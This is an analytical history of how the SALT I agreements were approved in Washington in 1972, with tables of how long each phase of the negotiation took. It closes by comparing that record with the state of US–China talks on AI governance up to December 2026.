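In a letter to Nixon of 10 June, published by the Department of State (1972), Secretary of State Rogers gave the official reason for not making the Interim Agreement a treaty. It was limited in scope and would apply only until the two countries had negotiated a fuller treaty on offensive weapons. Nixon still needed Congress to approve it, because the 1961 law that created the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency barred the government from limiting American armaments except by treaty or with legislation from Congress. White House aides discussed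 the need and precedents for a joint resolution in a conversation indexed in the Miller Center's *Secret White House Tapes*. They also planned telephone calls to congressional leaders and expected opposition from Senators Henry Jackson and Barry Goldwater.

The joint resolution had a political advantage that Rogers did not mention. If all 100 senators voted, 34 could block a treaty, and the higher Soviet missile ceilings were the part of the package most likely to attract that many opponents. To defeat a joint resolution, opponents needed a majority in either house. But Nixon also had to get the agreement through the House.

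The Interim Agreement provided that it could enter into force only if the ABM Treaty did. The two governments understood that, until then, neither would do anything the texts prohibited without first giving notice that it did not intend to approve them. Congress could therefore take its time reviewing the texts without leaving either country free to build what they prohibited.

The table shows the steps by which the two agreements were approved in Washington. The dates of ratification and entry into force come from Russian Life's *1972 ABM Treaty* (2012) and FAS's *Interim Agreement* (1972), which print them with the texts. The date of submission to Congress comes from the Nixon Library.

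| 1972 | ABM Treaty | Interim Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 13 June | Nixon submits it to the Senate | Nixon submits it to both houses |
| 21 July | Senate Foreign Relations Committee approves it | The same committee approves it |
| 3 August | Senate consents, 88–2 | – |
| 18 August | – | House approves it, 330–7 |
| 14 September | – | Senate adopts the Jackson amendment, 56–35 |
| 25 September | – | House accepts the Senate's version, 308–4 |
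| 30 September | Nixon ratifies it | Nixon signs the joint resolution |
| 3 October | Governments exchange ratifications; in force | Governments exchange notices of acceptance; in force |

### The hearings

On 15 June Nixon spoke to members of five congressional committees. According to the Nixon Foundation's *RN briefs congressional officials on arms reduction* (2011), he told them that he was not asking them to accept his decision "on blind faith" and that Kissinger would take their questions. Kissinger then briefed them, in a session whose recording runs 80 minutes. This mattered because Kissinger, as a personal adviser to the president, did not testify at the committees' own hearings. Rogers, Laird, Smith and Admiral Moorer testified instead, although they had known much less than Kissinger about how the agreements were reached.

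Kissinger's staff had prepared for attacks on the ABM Treaty from people who wanted more missile defence. The *Special SALT Briefing Notes* predicted that critics would call the permitted defence of American ICBMs worthless and complain that nothing had reduced the Soviet threat to those missiles. The administration could answer that running a real site would provide useful experience, but the notes predicted that critics would say the test range at Kwajalein, in the Pacific, already provided enough. The notes also predicted complaints that Moscow's defences would at least be useful against Chinese, British or French missiles.

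The critics made a valid point about Washington's defences, but it was a weak argument against the treaty, which allowed the site but did not require it. Congress did not fund it, and according to the U.S. Army's *SMDC History*, the administration quietly dropped its support in the face of congressional and popular opposition.

The Interim Agreement was harder to defend because its ceilings allowed the Soviet Union more missiles than the United States. Administration witnesses answered that the United States was ahead in MIRVs, long-range bombers, overseas bases and technology generally. Jackson was not persuaded. An account printed in the Congressional Record (1972) on 11 August quotes him as saying that "you cannot freeze technology" and that in a permanent treaty technology could not substitute for numbers.

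Both sides were right about different periods. The American lead in warheads outlasted the agreement's five years, so the administration's answer was a reasonable defence of a temporary freeze. But that lead was supposed to make up for the unequal launcher limits, and if those limits had become permanent, Soviet MIRVs would eventually have erased the lead. The Heritage Foundation's *SALT I Revisited*, written during the later debate over SALT II, argues for judging such assurances by how well those given in 1972 had held up.

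Senators who wanted more arms control complained instead that the agreements did too little. Edmund Muskie, a Democrat from Maine, supported approval in a speech reprinted in the Congressional Record, but wanted both countries to show "comparable self-restraint" in weapons the agreements did not cover. He said that in approving them, Congress would also endorse further talks on reductions and on the quality of weapons. Muskie had little reason to vote against the agreements, since rejecting them would have brought neither reductions nor limits on quality.

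### The weapons that came with the agreements

Meanwhile, the administration was asking for more weapons. Laird told Congress he could support the agreements only if it also funded new strategic programmes, chiefly the Trident submarine and the B-1 bomber. He also wanted money to begin work on a long-range cruise missile for submarines. The Joint Chiefs made their support conditional on assurances of continued modernisation, vigorous research and good intelligence about Soviet compliance.

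One argument for these programmes, as for Safeguard earlier, was that they would be useful in bargaining. The freeze allowed all of them, since it did not limit bombers or cruise missiles and would expire before the first Trident submarines were ready. Laird's demands reassured conservatives that the United States would not fall behind, but they also made the agreements look to liberals like an excuse for a new round of spending. Conservatives could still vote for the agreements because the programmes would continue, and liberals could do so because they could oppose each programme separately when its budget came up.

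Congress approved the agreement without knowing about Nixon's private letter to Brezhnev on American submarine launchers or the secret clarification on older Soviet submarines, which Kissinger and Dobrynin signed while the agreement was before Congress. Disclosing them probably would not have changed the result, but both concerned the submarine limits and the balance of numbers, the subject on which Jackson was pressing the administration hardest.

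### Jackson's amendment

Jackson wanted Congress to say that the Interim Agreement's unequal numbers must not be a model for the next treaty, but he did not try to defeat the agreement itself. His amendment to the joint resolution urged Nixon to make sure that, under any later treaty, American ceilings on "intercontinental strategic forces" were at least as high as Soviet ones. It cited the equality of the ABM Treaty as the principle to follow.

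The word "intercontinental" left out the American forward-based systems, so Jackson was asking for equality under the American definition of a strategic weapon. Soviet negotiators had been disputing that definition since 1970.

Senator J. William Fulbright, the chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, led the opposition to Jackson. He and his allies thought that the two arsenals were too different to compare category by category and should be judged on whether they were equal overall. The administration had made a similar argument for the Interim Agreement, saying that bombers and warheads made up for a smaller number of missiles, and it weakened that argument by supporting Jackson.

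The administration gave no sign of accepting Jackson's reasoning until the Foreign Relations Committee had sent both agreements to the full Senate without reservations. It moved closer to his position after he dropped a tougher proposal, which included a threat to abandon the agreement in response to a Soviet buildup. The Senate adopted the amendment on 14 September by 56 votes to 35, according to Voteview's roll-call record, *Key Vote 92nd Congress > Senate > Vote 824*.

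The House had already passed its own version without the amendment, by 330–7 (Voteview, *92nd Congress > House > Vote 566*). Normally, a conference of members from both houses would have reconciled the texts, and House members could have tried to weaken Jackson's wording there. On 18 September Nixon spoke to Jackson for nine minutes. Their subjects included the Interim Agreement, the House Foreign Affairs Committee, the senators who would attend a conference and "possible administration actions", according to the Nixon Presidential Materials Staff's *Tape Subject Log*.

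One minute after that conversation ended, Nixon was talking to William Timmons, his chief aide for relations with Congress. According to the Nixon Presidential Materials Staff, their subjects included the Jackson amendment, the House leaders and the committee's chairman, Thomas Morgan. Voteview's *92nd Congress > House > Vote 594* records that a week later the House accepted the Senate's version directly, so the conference was unnecessary. The logs list only topics, not what Nixon promised or ordered, but the sequence strongly suggests that he helped to get the amendment through the House.

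Nixon had good reasons to help Jackson, a leading Democratic expert on defence who had fought for Safeguard when Nixon needed votes for it. Jackson's amendment did not alter the Interim Agreement, so Moscow did not have to accept any new terms. It only urged the president to act, which left Nixon legally free in the next negotiation. His negotiators could also use it to tell the Soviet delegation that Congress would not accept unequal numbers again.

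The amendment constrained Nixon more in practice than its wording required. A permanent treaty on offensive weapons would need the votes of two thirds of the Senate, and 56 senators had now voted for equal limits, so a president who negotiated unequal ones could expect to lose. In 1974 Brezhnev and Nixon's successor, Gerald Ford, agreed on a total of 2,400 long-range missiles and bombers for each country, without counting the American forward-based aircraft. This matched what Jackson had asked for, though the vote on his amendment was surely not the only reason.

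Jackson also wanted changes to the negotiating team. On 30 September, the day Nixon signed the joint resolution, he and Kissinger talked with Jackson about the arms control agency. The Nixon Presidential Materials Staff lists Raymond Garthoff's name here, near the words "loyalty" and "ideology", and notes a discussion of Lieutenant General Edward Rowny's background. Rowny later replaced General Allison as the Joint Chiefs' representative on the delegation. By 13 December, according to the Nixon Presidential Library's *Tape Subject Log*, Nixon was discussing Jackson's recommendations for the agency. The subjects included eliminating it, cutting staff and appointing a new chief negotiator. Such changes seem unfair to a delegation that had written most of the ABM Treaty and had been kept out of the decisions on submarines that Jackson most disliked.

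The September conversation also touched on a different Jackson amendment, later the better known of the two, which made trade benefits for the Soviet Union depend on whether it allowed Jews to emigrate. Nixon had used linkage to seek Soviet help in Vietnam, and Jackson was now using it on an agreement Nixon wanted.

### Why the treaty waited

The Senate consented to the ABM Treaty on 3 August, with two senators voting against it. One was James Buckley of New York, according to SRMSC, a website about the Safeguard complex in North Dakota. Nixon did not ratify the treaty for another 58 days, and it entered into force three days after that. He waited for the Interim Agreement because the bargain of May 1971 had tied the two agreements together, though the treaty's terms did not require him to wait. If he had ratified the treaty in August and Congress had then rejected or stalled the Interim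 Agreement, he would have ended up with the ABM-only agreement that he had refused in December 1970.

The Foreign Relations Committee approved both texts on 21 July. The full Senate approved the treaty on 3 August but did not vote on the Jackson amendment until 14 September. Jackson was not responsible for all of this 42-day gap, because Congress was in recess for part of August and early September, around the Republican convention. According to the Army's history, the goal was for the Senate to approve the treaty by mid-August, because negotiators hoped to resume work in October. The Senate met that goal, but Congress did not finish with the Interim Agreement until 25 September.

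### Soviet ratification and the exchange of 3 October

In the Soviet Union, the Presidium of the Supreme Soviet ratified treaties. This small body, chaired by Podgorny, acted for the legislature between its short sessions. The dates printed with the American texts cover only the steps in Washington, but the Presidium must have completed ratification by 3 October, when the two governments exchanged the documents.

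Soviet approval was a formality because the Politburo had already decided in May to accept the agreements, and no independent legislature could reverse that decision. Soviet leaders had little reason to ratify long before the Americans, since Congress could still have changed or rejected the Interim Agreement. There was a real risk of failure only in Washington, and the American timetable effectively determined when the agreements entered into force.

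Nixon signed the joint resolution, Public Law 92-448 (reprinted in *United States*, 1973), on 30 September. In *Remarks on Signing a Joint Resolution Approving the Interim Agreement* (Nixon, 1972), he called the process a "cooperative venture" and said he had wanted Congress to reach its own conclusion. He and Kissinger met Gromyko and Dobrynin on 2 October to discuss SALT and the negotiations to follow. The next day Gromyko attended the ceremony in Washington at which both agreements entered into force.

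### Why approval was quick

Approval took less time than it might have, even with the dispute over Jackson's amendment. The Senate had taken more than eight months after the signing of the Non-Proliferation Treaty to consent to it, partly because of the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia and the 1968 election. The 1972 election, by contrast, helped approval. Nixon's Moscow trip was a popular success, and he addressed a joint session of Congress the evening he returned. Democrats controlled both houses, but most of them had wanted arms control for years and could hardly campaign against it. Nixon's long record as an anti-communist made it difficult for Republicans to accuse him of being soft on Moscow.

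The modest terms probably mattered at least as much. Rogers's letter shows that the ABM Treaty required the United States to give up little. It could keep building its site at Grand Forks, North Dakota, and had to dismantle only the work begun near Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana. The treaty did not affect other large radars that Washington was planning, and verification required no change in how either country ran its satellites. The Soviet Union kept its system around Moscow. Since the Interim Agreement left out bombers and MIRVs, it did not interfere with the main American programmes either. An agreement that required deep cuts would have given the armed services and their supporters in Congress much more to oppose.

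The unequal ceilings were the best argument against approval, and the administration answered it by stressing that they were temporary. As the Aerospace Corporation notes, the Interim Agreement provided that its terms would not prejudice those of a later one. Smith had also told the Soviet delegation on 9 May that failure to agree on fuller offensive limits within five years could justify an American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty. Jackson's amendment delayed approval by several weeks, but it added to these assurances and so let senators who disliked the numbers object and still vote for the agreement. The Interim Agreement expired in October 1977 without a replacement, and both governments said they would keep observing the unequal limits while they negotiated.

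## Which phases took the most time

The longest phase of SALT I was the first part of the formal talks, which lasted 549 days from the opening in Helsinki to the announcement of May 1971. The second longest was the 454 days between the invasion of Czechoslovakia and the Helsinki opening. The table shows the length of each phase in days and as a share of the total time, counted first from Glassboro and then from Johnson's letter of 21 January 1967.

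| Phase | Dates | Days | Share from Glassboro | Share from the letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter to Glassboro | 21 January – 23 June 1967 | 153 | – | 7.3% |
| Glassboro to Soviet acceptance | 23 June 1967 – 1 July 1968 | 374 | 19.4% | 18.0% |
| Acceptance to invasion | 1 July – 20 August 1968 | 50 | 2.6% | 2.4% |
| Invasion to Helsinki | 20 August 1968 – 17 November 1969 | 454 | 23.5% | 21.8% |
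| Helsinki to the announcement | 17 November 1969 – 20 May 1971 | 549 | 28.5% | 26.4% |
| Announcement to signature | 20 May 1971 – 26 May 1972 | 372 | 19.3% | 17.9% |
| Signature to entry into force | 26 May – 3 October 1972 | 130 | 6.7% | 6.2% |
| Total | | | 1,929 days | 2,082 days |

If the count starts at the Glassboro summit, the two countries took 878 days (46%) to begin formal talks, 921 days (48%) to complete them and 130 days (7%) to approve the agreements. If it starts at the letter, the period before the talks grows to 1,031 days (50%) and the talks' share falls to 44%. The period before the talks is longer than the talks themselves for any starting date before 11 May 1967.

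Reasonable starting dates fall on both sides of that line. The encyclopedia article *SALT Treaties* dates the first American proposal to December 1966. Counting from Moscow's March 1966 instruction to Dobrynin would make the wait 1,340 days. FAS's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)* begins in January 1964, when the United States suggested at a disarmament conference in Geneva that the two sides explore a verified freeze on strategic weapons. Starting there would make the wait nearly six years. But the 1964 suggestion led to no bilateral exchange that either side followed up, so the 1967 letter is a better place to start.

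The date the wait ended is also debatable. The two governments announced the first Helsinki round as a "preliminary discussion", and the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs' *Bilateral Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT)* (1975) treats Vienna, on 16 April 1970, as the real opening. This is a fair way to count, since neither delegation brought a proposal to Helsinki. It makes the wait 1,028 days even from Glassboro and the negotiation only 771, so the formal talks were the shorter part whichever of the two starting dates is used.

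### Days in session and in recess

The delegations were apart for almost half of the formal talks.

| Round | City | Dates | Days in session | Recess afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Helsinki | 17 November – 22 December 1969 | 35 | 115 |
| 2 | Vienna | 16 April – 14 August 1970 | 120 | 80 |
| 3 | Helsinki | 2 November – 18 December 1970 | 46 | 87 |
| 4 | Vienna | 15 March – 28 May 1971 | 74 | 41 |
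| 5 | Helsinki | 8 July – 24 September 1971 | 78 | 52 |
| 6 | Vienna | 15 November 1971 – 4 February 1972 | 81 | 53 |
| 7 | Helsinki | 28 March – 26 May 1972 | 59 | – |
| Total | | | 493 | 428 |

The recesses became much shorter after the two governments announced in May 1971 what they had agreed to negotiate. The first three recesses averaged 94 days and the last three averaged 49. The delegations were in session 49% of the time before the announcement and 61% afterwards. The session total excludes the opening day of each round, and including those days would add seven.

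Even while the talks were in session, the delegations did not meet formally on most days. In *European Security, SALT and U.S.-European Relations*, Barnaby, Haagerup and colleagues (1972) count 127 sessions from the opening to the signing, or about one for every four days that the delegations were in the same city. If each session took a full day, formal meetings took up 6% of the 2,082 days between Johnson's letter and entry into force. This figure leaves out much useful work, including that of Garthoff's small group on future technologies and all the exchanges between Kissinger and Dobrynin.

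The American government used the recesses mainly to decide what to say next. The State Department's index to its SALT documents lists National Security Council discussions among the preparations for at least five of the six later rounds, along with papers from the Joint Chiefs, the Defense Department and the disarmament agency. Officials also had to consult allies. The government developed its first real proposals during the first recess. As the second round opened, Nixon wrote in *Message to Ambassador Gerard C. Smith, Chief of the United States Delegation* that Smith's new instructions would let him move on from "general explorations". Yet Nixon ordered the options for those instructions only on 27 March, the 95th day of a 115-day recess, so the government probably did not need the whole recess.

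Kissinger made his secret offer during the third recess, in the winter of 1970–71, and there was more movement on the central dispute in that recess than in the round before it. In the summer of 1970, by contrast, the delegations were in session while the Americans were still reviewing their position. The Office of the Historian's list of documents from that round includes three new presidential decision memoranda and at least three meetings of the Verification Panel. Abolishing the recesses would therefore not have saved 428 days, because Washington would have done more of its reviewing while the delegations were in session.

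### What caused the delay

The 2,082 days can also be divided by the cause of delay. The table counts each day under the main obstacle to the next step. Preparation is included in internal review, and approval has its own row because it was a separate stage.

| Main cause | Periods counted | Days | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unwillingness to start | January 1967 – July 1968; Soviet delay after 30 July 1969 | 637 | 31% |
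| Outside shocks | 30 September – 5 November 1968 | 36 | 2% |
| Change of government | 5 November 1968 – 20 January 1969 | 76 | 4% |
| Internal review and preparation | July – September 1968; January – July 1969; Helsinki to Vienna, 1969–70 | 432 | 21% |
| Substantive disagreement | 16 April 1970 – 20 May 1971 | 399 | 19% |
| Drafting | 20 May 1971 – 26 May 1972 | 372 | 18% |
| Approval | 26 May – 3 October 1972 | 130 | 6% |

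The shares add up to 101% because of rounding. A more serious problem is that several of the causes overlap, so a different judgement about which one mattered most can move hundreds of days from one cause to another.

The biggest overlap is in the first row. If Moscow put off talks in 1967 because it expected them to freeze Soviet inferiority, then the delay was already a disagreement about substance. *SALT Treaties* takes roughly this view, saying that the Soviet Union equivocated until numerical parity was in sight. Moving the 527 days before July 1968 into the disagreement row would raise that row to 926 days, or 44% of the total, and leave 110 days of plain unwillingness.

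The table attributes 36 days of delay to the invasion of Czechoslovakia, because after the election Nixon's opposition was enough by itself to prevent a summit. Attributing the whole period from Kosygin's proposed date to Helsinki to the invasion would raise the figure to 413. The figure for the transfer of power also depends on where the count ends. It is 76 days if the count stops at the inauguration and 218 if it includes the time until Nixon's offer in June, which the table treats as review.

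The United States also continued preparing while Moscow was silent in 1969. The Office of the Historian describes that whole year up to the Helsinki talks as a nine-month period of preparation. The table still attributes the last 110 days to Moscow because Rogers had offered an earlier date.

Drafting and disagreement are just as hard to separate in the final year. The table counts all 372 days as drafting, but the two sides disagreed about the number of ABM sites for most of that time and about submarines from January 1972. If the time after the sixth round is counted as disagreement, drafting falls to 260 days and disagreement rises to 511.

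After the delegations first exchanged proposals, disagreement and drafting together took 771 days, or 37% of the total, wherever one draws the line between the two. Outside events delayed the process only before the talks began. Neither the American invasion of Cambodia, which came during a round of talks, nor the mining of Haiphong, 18 days before the signing, suspended the negotiation.

That does not prove that talks are safe from politics once they open. Sokov (2025), in *Lessons Learned and Not Learned from Cold War Arms Control Negotiations*, argues that progress in arms control followed the state of relations between the two countries, and that Vietnam only appeared to be an exception. In Sokov's account, Nixon limited the war's effect on relations because he wanted détente, and arms control benefited along with everything else. Soviet leaders made a similar choice in May 1972. If the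 governments had been less interested, the same events could easily have ended the talks.

Sokov also compares a negotiation to climbing a hill, where the early compromises are slow and progress speeds up after the top. SALT I roughly fits, since the two governments took 549 days to agree on a four-sentence bargain and then 372 days, with shorter recesses, to turn it into two detailed agreements. But from August 1971 they were also working towards a summit date, so it's impossible to tell from this negotiation alone how much of the faster pace came from the deadline and how much from having already made the early compromises.

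### If the talks had opened on 30 September 1968

If the Soviet Union had not invaded Czechoslovakia and the delegations had met in Geneva on the date Kosygin proposed, the formal talks would have opened 413 days earlier. How much earlier they would have ended depends on whether Nixon would have suspended them, and for how long. Each row of the table assumes that the talks would still have taken 921 days, excluding any suspension, and that Moscow would have resumed as soon as Nixon was ready.

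| Assumption | Days saved | Date of signature |
|---|---|---|
| Nixon continues Johnson's talks without a break | 413 | 9 April 1971 |
| Nixon suspends them for 142 days and keeps the progress made | 271 | 29 August 1971 |
| Nixon suspends them for 142 days and starts again | 159 | 19 December 1971 |

The simple subtraction in the first row gives an odd result, with Brezhnev signing on the last day of the Soviet party congress, which in reality delayed even a draft letter. Nixon would also have had to adopt his predecessor's position as soon as he took office, which would have been very unlike him.

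The real outcome would probably have fallen between those in the other two rows. Nixon would not have discarded all of Johnson's work, since Nixon's own review kept a version of it as an option. A delegation that had spent sixteen weeks in Geneva would also have known much more about Soviet views than Smith's did when it reached Helsinki.

Even 159 days may be an overestimate. The bargain depended on the Soviet Union reaching parity and on Safeguard's troubles in Congress, and earlier talks in Geneva would not have brought about either one sooner. If the talks had opened in September, they might just have been deadlocked for longer.

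### If the bargain had come in December 1970

The Soviet Union formally offered an ABM-only agreement in the third round, which ended on 18 December 1970. If Nixon had replied at once with the terms Kissinger proposed three weeks later, and Moscow had accepted before the round ended, the two sides would have reached the bargain 153 days earlier. If everything after it had taken as long as it did, Nixon and Brezhnev would have signed on 25 December 1971, and the agreements would have entered into force on 3 May 1972.

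This assumes that the delegations would have started on the new terms immediately, but 87 of the 153 days were recess. If they had kept to their calendar and returned to Vienna on 15 March, they would have gained 66 days of work. Those days would still have been useful, because the delegations spent most of the actual fourth round on a hopeless American proposal to allow the United States four ABM sites and the Soviet Union one.

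It also assumes that Moscow could have decided in days. After Kissinger made the offer on 9 January, he and Dobrynin needed 131 days to produce an announcement. If those 131 days had started on 18 December, the announcement would have come on 28 April, only 22 days earlier. This seems the most realistic estimate, because the party congress would still have caused a delay.

The final date might then have come half a year earlier, or no earlier at all. According to Garrity and Mahan, Kissinger originally planned for the leaders to sign at a summit in the autumn of 1971. An announcement in April might have kept that plan alive. If it had not, and the two governments had still settled on 22 May 1972 for the summit, texts ready in April would probably have waited for the ceremony.

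One can't add the two time savings to get an agreement 566 days early, because talks that opened in 1968 would have reached a different point by December 1970. The Soviets might not have made an ABM-only offer for Nixon to answer.

### Why subtraction overstates the saving

Removing one delay saves its full length only if nothing else would have held up the talks during that time. If Moscow had accepted the American offer at once in the summer of 1969, for example, the talks would have opened 110 days earlier, on 30 July. But Smith's delegation still had no agreed proposal in November, and Nixon did not approve one until the following April. Opening in July could have led to the same preliminary discussion, followed by a recess of 225 days instead of 115.

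Governments also did some necessary work while they waited. American officials used 1969 to study which limits they could verify. If the talks had started sooner, they would have had to do this during the talks, which would certainly have used up some of the time saved. In his February 1971 report to Congress, reprinted in the University of Groningen's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT)*, Nixon defended the effort by saying that in earlier negotiations the government had usually settled on a single proposal its own agencies could agree on, which often made it rigid at the table. The 1969 review was supposed to provide alternatives. It is debatable how well that worked, since the delegation still often waited weeks for new instructions.

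The dates of the American elections, the Soviet party congress and the congressional recess did not depend on the negotiators. Being ready a month earlier saves no time if the next chance to decide is still on the same day, but it may save six months if it allows the leaders to meet before an election.

A freeze in 1968 would have required far greater concessions from Moscow than the one it accepted in 1972, so there is no reason to expect it to have taken the same amount of time to negotiate.

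An earlier start could in principle have shortened the process by more than the number of days removed. It might have prevented some of the later disputes, especially if it had led to a ban on MIRV tests, though neither Johnson nor Nixon wanted one. Sokov adds that delegations already at work can take advantage of a sudden improvement in relations. The test-ban talks of the late 1950s, for example, stalled for years and then produced a treaty within months after the Cuban missile crisis. For SALT I, however, nearly all the specific evidence suggests that the saving would have been smaller than the number of days removed.

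### What one case can tell a forecaster

SALT I shows that two hostile nuclear powers can get from a first proposal to a binding agreement in 2,082 days. It is a very weak basis for predicting how long another negotiation would take, such as one between the United States and China on AI. If we know only that two negotiations are of the same general kind, the second has an even chance of taking longer than the first, and we can't say how much longer.

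SALT II involved the same two governments and largely the same weapons as SALT I, but its time was divided very differently. It opened in November 1972, within two months of the first agreements entering into force, so it had almost no pre-negotiation phase, which had taken half the time in SALT I. The formal talks lasted about 79 months, against 30 for SALT I, and Brezhnev and President Jimmy Carter signed the treaty on 18 June 1979. SALT II then failed in the approval phase, which had taken only 6% of the time in SALT I. Carter withdrew the treaty from the Senate after Soviet troops entered Afghanistan, and it never entered into force. A forecaster should therefore be very reluctant to apply SALT I's percentages to anything else.

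Two cases are enough only for a rough estimate of how long formal talks take. A third negotiation from the same pool would be equally likely to take less than 30 months, between 30 and 79 months, or more than 79 months. Even this is optimistic, because both negotiations produced a signed agreement. A proposal that went nowhere, like the American one of January 1964, has no duration to include. Sokov estimates that Washington and Moscow spent only about five of the years between 1992 and 2025 negotiating on arms control.

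The participants' forecasts may be more informative than the total duration, since they show how badly well-informed people could misjudge the timing. In March 1967 Thompson proposed starting the talks on 12 April, but they opened 950 days after that date. Kosygin chose 30 September 1968 after both governments had agreed to talk, and that date was still 413 days too early. In January 1971, with the formal talks under way, Kissinger hoped for a signature that autumn, but it came six to eight months later than he had hoped.

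Clark Clifford's estimate was much closer. He warned, in late November 1968 by the State Department's dating, that Nixon's team might need a year, and the talks opened just under a year later. He was a little lucky, because Nixon's team offered to start in July and the Soviets caused the rest of the delay. But he was the only one of the four who allowed for a change of government, while the other three gave dates by which they hoped to start or finish. Their forecasts became more accurate as the process advanced. The one made before Moscow agreed to talk was off by two and a half years, the next by a little over a year, and the one made once the delegations were meeting by some months. This slim evidence suggests that timing is most uncertain before both governments have agreed to negotiate.

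## Whether a US–China agreement on AI could be reached faster

The United States and China could agree on a narrow rule about AI in much less than SALT I's 2,082 days, but a limit on how capable AI systems may become would probably take longer. By 6 December 2026 neither government had publicly proposed such a limit. They had agreed to discuss the risks of AI and to warn each other about serious incidents, which are far easier to agree on than a limit.

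### What would count as comparable

The SALT I agreements bound both governments, and each could use its own satellites to check the other's compliance. They also stopped some weapons construction that would otherwise have gone ahead. A comparable agreement on AI would also have to be binding and verifiable, and to stop some work that would otherwise go ahead. It might, for example, cap the computing power that developers use to train a model, or forbid them to release models that fail agreed tests.

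A dialogue, a hotline or a joint declaration does not meet this standard, though it can be useful. The 1971 agreements on nuclear accidents and the hotline were easy to reach because they limited no weapons, so if the US and China quickly agreed on a hotline, that would be poor evidence that they would also agree quickly on limits to AI.

### The record to December 2026

American and Chinese officials first held formal talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. They issued no joint statement and held no second round before President Joe Biden left office. In November 2024, Biden and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement included no means of checking compliance and did not require either military to give up anything it was known to want.

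Donald Trump and Xi took up the subject again in Beijing in May 2026. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said afterwards that they had agreed to hold talks on AI between the two governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). In July the press reported that the talks would take place in September, the first on AI since Trump returned to office, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026).

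The two countries have held the dialogue at least once. On 20 September the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, discussed AI during trade negotiations in New York. The official Chinese report, in China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), has one sentence on AI. Four days after the meeting, China's commerce ministry called it the first dialogue on AI under the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

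Xi then made a state visit to Washington, and afterwards both governments announced a regular AI dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. They published separate texts, which ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes side by side. The table compares these texts, as well as the two accounts of the next meeting between Trump and Xi, in Shenzhen on 19 November.

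| Point | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | "Super Intelligence", or SI | AI |
| Next session of the dialogue | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Channel for incidents | Agreed to establish one | Agreed to establish one |
| Military AI, discussed in Shenzhen | Humans must be involved in any major military action | AI must always remain under human control; no military agreement mentioned |

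It is unclear whether the November session took place. Bessent said in September that senior officials would meet in Shenzhen in about two months to discuss AI risks and the incident channel, according to the Hong Kong Economic Journal's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*. But Xiong's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the Chinese account of the Shenzhen summit, does not mention a session of the dialogue, and neither do Bessent's reported remarks after the trip. On 24 November, a photo caption in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still gave the session as due that month, and there seems to be no public report of one by 6 December. Officials may have met without announcing it, or they may have counted the leaders' conversation as the session.

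The claim about military AI also needs some caution, since it comes from a television interview that Bessent gave on 20 November, reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A week later Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, pointed out that neither side had explained how the agreement would work. Xi's remark about human control is compatible with Bessent's account but much vaguer. The two governments have described the same summit differently before. After the May meeting, the White House announced agreed positions on Iran and North Korea that Chinese statements did not affirm, according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* (2026).

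### How far along the two countries are

On the stages used for SALT I, the dialogue has advanced quickly and a limit has not begun.

| Stage | SALT I | US–China dialogue and incident channel | US–China limit on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | January 1967 | By May 2026 | None in public |
| Acceptance | July 1968 | May 2026 | – |
| Formal talks | November 1969 | 20 September 2026 | – |
| Agreement | May 1972 | September 2026, in separate statements | – |
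| In operation | October 1972 | Unclear | – |

The United States and China held their first session on AI about four months after the Beijing summit, while 1,031 days passed between Johnson's 1967 letter proposing arms talks and the first SALT session in Helsinki, under Nixon. But Scott Bessent and He Lifeng were already meeting about trade and only had to add AI to the agenda.

The US–China talks compare less well with SALT I if the count starts from the Geneva meeting. By 6 December 2026, 936 days had passed since that meeting. At the same point in SALT I, in August 1969, Moscow had publicly agreed to negotiate limits and Washington had offered a date for the first session. This comparison is a little unfair to the Geneva officials, who did not go there to propose limits. But no limit has been proposed yet, so there is no later starting date to use instead. A proposal made on 6 December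 2026 that took exactly as long as SALT I would produce a binding agreement on 18 August 2032.

### Who has a reason to wait

Moscow probably put off missile talks while the balance was against it, and by 1970 Washington was the side with a reason to hurry. In late 2026 neither Washington nor Beijing seemed to think that time was against it. Bessent said that China was probably many years behind in advanced chips, and that American companies had to keep their lead. Chinese state media and commentators said that Washington had asked for AI talks because it feared losing the race, according to Asia Times (2026), and that further American restrictions would only make Chinese companies more self-sufficient. Both governments may expect to be stronger in two years, which would give each good reason to put off an agreement until then.

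Which country objected more would depend on the form of the limit. If Chinese models were seven months behind American ones, a freeze on the day of signature would make that gap permanent, which is what Gromyko complained about in 1967. Under a common ceiling set above both countries' models, American developers would reach the limit and stop, and Chinese developers would catch up a few months later. China would probably prefer the ceiling, but American officials who regard the lead as a form of security would find it hard to accept.

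Both governments could accept SALT I because each could tell its own critics that it was ahead in something. The Soviet Union kept more launchers, and the United States kept more warheads. It is not obvious what comparable advantages the United States and China could each claim in an agreement on AI.

Beijing has also been wary of arms control with stronger countries. It has long refused to join American–Russian nuclear talks, arguing that its own arsenal is much smaller. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) quotes former American officials who defended the AI dialogue as a way for Washington to learn about China's advances and weaknesses. This is a sensible argument to make to Americans, but Chinese officials can also read it, and it gives them a reason to be suspicious of the dialogue.

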